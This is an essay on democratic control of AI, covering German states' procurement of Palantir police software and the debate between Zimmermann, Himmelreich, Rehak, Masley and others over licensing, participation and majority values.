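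Baden-Württemberg decided to use Palantir's software before the state's data protection commissioner had examined it, according to heise online's *Baden-Württemberg decides on the use of Palantir*. Social Democrats in the state parliament then had to ask who had negotiated with Palantir and when, in the Landtag motion *Verwendung der Palantir-Software in der Landesverwaltung Baden-Württemberg*. Nicklas (2026) explains in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht* that this matters for democracy as well as for privacy, because a parliament cannot hold ministers to account for software it does not understand.

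Zimmermann wants the public to have a say before such deals are final, but leaves the procedure open. In Baden-Württemberg, this would have required at least four steps before anyone signed. The interior ministry would have announced the planned purchase and named the supplier. The data protection commissioner would have tested the program. The ministry would have published a comparison with other options, including the shared police data hub that the IT security group AG KRITIS recommends in heise online's *Lower Saxony*. Parliament would then have debated the police law while it could still refuse the purchase. A citizens' panel could also have heard from detectives and civil rights lawyers and reported to parliament, but it would only have reached L1 because it could only advise.

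The public might still have approved the software. Supporters credit it with helping to solve murders and child abuse cases, and the state government told the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg that it knew of no comparable alternative that was ready to use. Early input might have changed the terms more than the decision, for instance by making the contract shorter and easier to leave.

Later input has achieved less. European Cloud (2026) reports that the state's Green party held a ballot of its members on Palantir, and that the five-year contract ends in 2030. The government took the result as support for its existing plan to switch to a European product by then, not as an instruction to leave at once. Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einführung der Palantir-Software in der Landesverwaltung Baden-Württemberg* shows that legislators in the current parliamentary term were still asking whether the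 government had signed or advertised any contract for developing the European product.

People disagree about how much control a state gives up with such a purchase. Bavaria's government says that an examination of the source code confirmed the software's security, and that nobody can reach the system from outside because it runs in the police's own data centre. AG KRITIS replies that Palantir's employees develop and maintain the data connections, so they can see how the system processes data and may be able to reach the data itself. Ulrich Kelber, a former federal data protection commissioner, argues in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* (2026) that such systems shift power from citizens to the state and from the state to private companies.

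Hesse's licence is due to expire in 2027, according to n-tv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026). Bavaria's contract runs until April 2027, and the state can extend it by a year up to four times. Both states can therefore hold the debate that Zimmermann wants before they commit again. In Lower Saxony, the governing Social Democrats and Greens already oppose buying the software. Federal bills would allow the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police to use automated data analysis. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, criticizes the bills for leaving open how to prevent discrimination and keep humans in control.

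### Whether public control is possible

Some critics consider public control unattainable because a few firms already dominate AI and most citizens, along with many elected officials, do not understand the systems. Zimmermann calls these concerns reasonable. The reply to them is that fatalism is self-fulfilling. This reply relies on journalists and activists to show people what is at stake, so that people can start to take part and more becomes politically possible.

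Rainer Rehak, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute, makes a more specific version of the objection. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) argues that control of large AI systems "can hardly be democratized", although control of small, specialized ones might be. Building a large language model takes data from around the world, enormous computing power and a great deal of human labour, much of it outsourced to poorer countries. The developer has to repeat much of this work to keep the system up to date. Rehak thinks free software libraries and downloadable mid-sized models do not change this, because communities still lack the other resources. Rehak compares such AI to nuclear power, which only powerful organizations can operate.

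Zimmermann's reply does not rebut this argument, because training a model would cost just as much if everyone were optimistic about democracy. But Rehak mainly denies that self-organized communities could build and run large systems, and most of the playbook does not require them to. The comparison with nuclear power even supports Zimmermann. Ordinary Germans never operated a reactor, yet their parliament passed a law to end nuclear power, and the last three reactors shut down in April 2023. Rehak also thinks that society should govern AI and that politicians have the regulatory measures to do so if they want to use them. The objection therefore weakens the case for publicly owned AI, at least if the aim is to match the largest private models, much more than the case for licensing, procurement rules or unions.

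The remaining difficulty is political, and the reply is partly right about it. Google's employees and the residents of DeForest got results because they did not assume that they would lose. But the employees could also withhold their labour, and the residents could withhold local consent. The Green members in Baden-Württemberg were active and informed too, yet the Palantir contract continued. To have an effect, the public needs to focus on a specific decision, such as a permit, a budget or a contract renewal, while refusal is still possible.

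There are few points at which the public can decide whether an advanced model is released, and a single country can create only some of them. Congress could require American companies to get permission before releasing a model anywhere. The parliament in Hesse can decline to renew a police licence, but it has no power over what OpenAI releases in California.

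## Objections to democratizing AI and the replies

Himmelreich, one of the best-known critics of democratizing AI, supports governing AI democratically but objects to the call for more people to take part, more directly, in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He published his paper in January 2022, before ChatGPT and before Zimmermann turned to the pace of release, but some of his five objections also apply to Zimmermann's later argument.

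### Himmelreich's five objections

Himmelreich argues first that the call to democratize AI is poorly justified, because AI does not need the kind of legitimation that participation provides. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) set out his reasoning in *Beyond Participatory AI*. Participation takes money and time and may produce worse-informed decisions, so it needs a justification. It would have one if AI coerced people, had pervasive effects on their lives or drew them into a system of cooperation. Himmelreich denies all three. He thinks AI is coercive only in areas that were already coercive, such as the courts, that its pervasive effects come from the structure of society, and that it neither creates nor extends systems of cooperation.

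This objection applies fully to Zimmermann because it denies that companies' decisions need any form of public authorization. Zimmermann's 2017 paper lists coercion and cooperation among the conditions that give people a claim to a say, so on those two points the disagreement may only be about whether AI meets the conditions.

Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI coerces people in a broader sense. Nobody has to use a particular program, but hospitals, banks and courts now rely on AI so much that citizens cannot opt out of it altogether. Maas and Moreno Inglés also reject the idea that social structures alone produce AI's effects, because developers build values into their systems. For instance, someone has to choose a definition of fairness, and that choice affects how the system treats different groups.

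The reply about coercion implies that barcodes are coercive, since people cannot opt out of them either, and few would accept that. The reply about effects is better, especially for dangerous systems. If a chatbot helped someone design a pathogen, the structure of society would explain little of the harm. Zimmermann's argument depends on companies exposing people to risks, so it does not need to show coercion. The argument is weaker for a hiring program that marks down applicants from poor districts, because much of that harm begins with employers' existing habits.

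Himmelreich's next objection, redundancy, is that democratization would overlap with existing governance. This counts against setting up a citizens' assembly on face recognition in a city whose elected council already decides the matter. It has little force against requiring companies to get a licence before they release an AI system, because an existing legislature would take charge of a decision that companies now make alone.

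The German police contracts fall in between. Baden-Württemberg had a parliament and a data protection commissioner, but its government chose Palantir without waiting for the commissioner. Himmelreich could say that the state needed to use its existing institutions in the right order rather than add new ones, and Zimmermann would have little reason to disagree.

Participation also takes resources, and Himmelreich thinks this leads to injustices. For example, a retired engineer has more time to attend public hearings on AI than a cleaner with two jobs, so the hearings would give the engineer more influence. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* raises a similar worry, that more participation could be "excessively costly, cumbersome, and inefficient", and proposes indirect democratic oversight instead. It also suggests that AI itself might reduce these burdens by letting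 people contest a system's decisions directly and helping them deliberate together.

The objection that democratizing AI costs too much is strong against proposals to consult everyone on every decision. Maas and Moreno Inglés accept it against such proposals, and cite the 2020 essay by Zimmermann, Di Rosa and Kim as an example. They would instead involve representative groups, and they expect the task to grow with a system's reach, from a medical tool to public administration software to something like ChatGPT.

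This objection mostly does not apply to Zimmermann's later proposals, because a regulator can refuse a licence and a union can negotiate without consulting the whole population. But in the journalism essay, Zimmermann describes the goal as more "direct democratic control". The objection would apply if that meant frequent referendums. Zimmermann's interest in methods other than voting, expressed in the abstract of the re:publica talk, suggests that it does not mean this.

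Himmelreich also objects that participation is "morally myopic", so that it produces oversights and moral problems of its own. For example, participants in a public consultation on chatbots might spend weeks discussing how chatbots talk to children and never consider the workers abroad who label the training data. This is a problem for Zimmermann too, since a small, well-informed group can also overlook things. Zimmermann relies on journalists and activists to widen the discussion, for instance by asking who funds AI research. But journalists need an audience, which gives them a reason to cover what people already care about.

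Himmelreich's last objection is that democratization is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt people to demand it. Maas and Moreno Inglés quote his view that democracy is "not well-equipped to afford a proper response" to injustice and oppression. This is a serious problem for the 2020 essay, which began with predictive policing. If most voters in a city are content with heavy policing of a Black neighbourhood, a vote on the software may endorse it. Zimmermann, Di Rosa and Kim can answer that they called changing the democratic agenda a prerequisite for tackling injustice, and a prerequisite may not be enough on its own.

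The same objection is much weaker against the later argument about who decides. If the complaint is that a few people make decisions for everyone, giving everyone else a share in those decisions addresses it directly, whether or not policing becomes fairer.

Himmelreich proposes improving the democratic quality of the administrative and executive side of government. For example, a regulator could publish its reasons for approving an AI system, hear from people the system would affect, and answer to a parliamentary committee. Himmelreich and Zimmermann could both support such an agency, even if it had the power to block a system's release. They would more likely disagree about whether citizens should also help decide which questions the agency takes up.

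### The eight "traps"

Zimmermann has since replied to sceptics as a group. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, which appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Zimmermann and colleagues identify eight "traps", arguments against democratizing AI that seem plausible at first but that they contend are misconceptions. They explain how to resist each one and offer a roadmap for developing other accounts of what democratizing AI means and whether it is desirable. The abstract does not list the eight arguments or mention Himmelreich.

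They conclude cautiously, granting that democratization "may well have drawbacks" and warning against dismissing it too early and for bad reasons. Refuting eight bad arguments against it would not answer any good ones, and would not by itself give anyone a reason to want democratic control. To answer Himmelreich's claim that AI does not call for democratic legitimation, Zimmermann needs a positive argument that companies' decisions require public authorization, which clearing up a misunderstanding cannot provide.

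Other parts of the dispute may well be misunderstandings. Zimmermann and colleagues separate disagreement about what democratizing AI means from disagreement about whether it is a good idea, but the first can look like the second. Someone who thinks the phrase means a referendum on every product will probably reject it, while someone who thinks it means licensing dangerous models may welcome it, even though both could vote for the same law. Himmelreich's objections about cost and redundancy depend heavily on which meaning is intended.

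Himmelreich's warning about worse-informed decisions is not a misunderstanding, and Zimmermann does not settle it when she replies, in the journalism essay, to the charge that democracies decide badly. Himmelreich can agree that democracy is better than rule by corporate boards and still deny that more participation would improve democracy.

### Whether a majority could impose its values

Masley worries about what the public might do with its control. He contrasts two visions of democracy. In a *pluralist* democracy, people with very different beliefs about the good life have some control over how the state governs them, but none of them can force the others to live their way. In a *homogenizing* democracy, the aim is to find the values that a good majority supposedly shares and organize society around them. Masley sees the second vision when opponents of data centres insist that "no one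 is asking for these". The slogan leaves out the many people who want to use AI, as if they were not part of the public.

Masley extends the worry to chatbots' answers. He cites polling in which more Americans have a positive than a negative opinion of Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy. He thinks a chatbot that reflected the median American's views would also give uncertain answers about evolution. He would prefer that communities with different outlooks have their own powerful models.

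A moderate proceduralist could answer as follows, though this is a reconstruction and not Zimmermann's own reply. A fair procedure treats people as equals, so it must include protections that a majority cannot vote away. In Masley's mostly Catholic town, residents could vote on how much traffic a new building may bring, but not on whether Muslims may have a mosque. They also could not ban chatbots merely because they dislike them, since Zimmermann's 2017 paper excludes mere preferences. A *moderate* proceduralist could also object to the result of a fair vote if it seriously harmed a minority.

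This reply handles the mosque case but works less well when a majority presents its dislikes as risks. Masley suspects that many opponents of data centres do this when they claim that the centres pollute water and make harmful noise, so a fair procedure would need someone independent to check such claims before a vote. Someone also has to decide which questions are off limits to the majority. If a constitutional court decided this, it would have its own agenda-setting power, and the public would have little control over how the court used it.

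The public could control whether a company may release a chatbot without also controlling what the chatbot says about, for example, the Civil War. But if the public has no say in the chatbot's answers, the company's staff decide them. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines arguments for involving the public in alignment, the work of making AI systems follow chosen values. The alternative is an "epistocratic" approach, which leaves the choice of values to people with special knowledge. Some arguments against that approach are instrumental, for example that it would worsen inequality. Others are non-instrumental, based on the idea that it is wrong for experts to impose their values on everyone else, whatever the consequences.

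The non-instrumental argument also creates a problem for supporters of democracy. If imposing values is wrong in itself, a majority that imposes them needs a justification too. The usual one is that the people who lost the vote had an equal say. Masley would presumably answer that an equal say is not enough in matters such as religion, and that letting each community have its own model avoids the problem.

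The proposal to give communities separate models suits chatbots, because people can choose which one to use, but a job applicant cannot choose which program an employer uses to sort applications. Cost is another problem, since few communities could pay for a model as capable as those the largest companies build.

Masley quotes an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, describes the most awkward case for supporters of public control. After two years of preparation, Google announced an ethics board of nine independent members, who could not legally block a technology and relied on the company for information. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Opponents objected to her past remarks about gay and transgender people and campaigned for other members to resign, arguing that staying implied they condoned her views.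 Three members left, then James did, and the board collapsed within a week. Suleyman says that Google's parent company, Alphabet, then lost its nerve about a plan to make DeepMind a more independent company with a duty to consider everyone its decisions affected.

Google had picked the board's members and could ignore their advice, so the board was far from the public control Zimmermann wants. The campaigners could also say that no voter had chosen James. Even so, Zimmermann's strategy relies on activists, and here activists helped end a modest attempt at outside scrutiny. A body that represented the American public would include many people with views like James's, and people who want public control of AI would have to work with them.

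### The responses in Zimmermann's book

The critics in Zimmermann's book take up several of these subjects. Chiara Cordelli writes about collective disempowerment, Ritwik Agrawal and Thomas Christiano about representative democracy and the harms of AI, and Nadia Urbinati about Zimmermann's idea of democratizing agenda-setting. Allison Stanger writes about renovating democracy, Regina Kreide about how AI language systems are changing public debate, and Mathias Risse about the various ways to make philosophical sense of AI. The publisher's contents list gives only the titles of these responses, and the "reviews" in its rights catalogue repeat its own description of the book.

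According to that description, Zimmermann acknowledges "the need for broader structural reforms". This is a larger concession if a procedure cannot be fair while a few companies hold most of the wealth and information.

Maas and Moreno Inglés warn of "participation-washing", in which a company invites people to contribute, uses their ideas for its own profit and gains a reputation for listening. They rank participation on a ladder that Sherry Arnstein devised in 1969. On the lowest rungs, officials educate or manipulate citizens. In the middle, they consult citizens but give their views little weight. At the top, citizens share or hold the power to decide. People whom developers invite to help design an AI system often cannot choose to stop it, so they never get near the top. Maas and Moreno Inglés therefore want new regulatory processes and external audits, and suggest exploring other ways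 of owning AI.

Zimmermann's programme meets some of these demands. A public that can refuse a release is high on Arnstein's ladder, and publicly owned AI is one of the alternatives to private ownership. But a licensing agency could follow fair rules and still hear mostly from companies that can afford lobbyists and their own research. A critic might conclude that the economic reforms have to come first. Zimmermann could reply that someone has to decide on those reforms too, and that imposing them without a fair procedure would repeat the original wrong. Economic and procedural reform would probably have to proceed together, starting with measures such as public funding for independent testing, which a legislature can pass before the economy becomes more equal.
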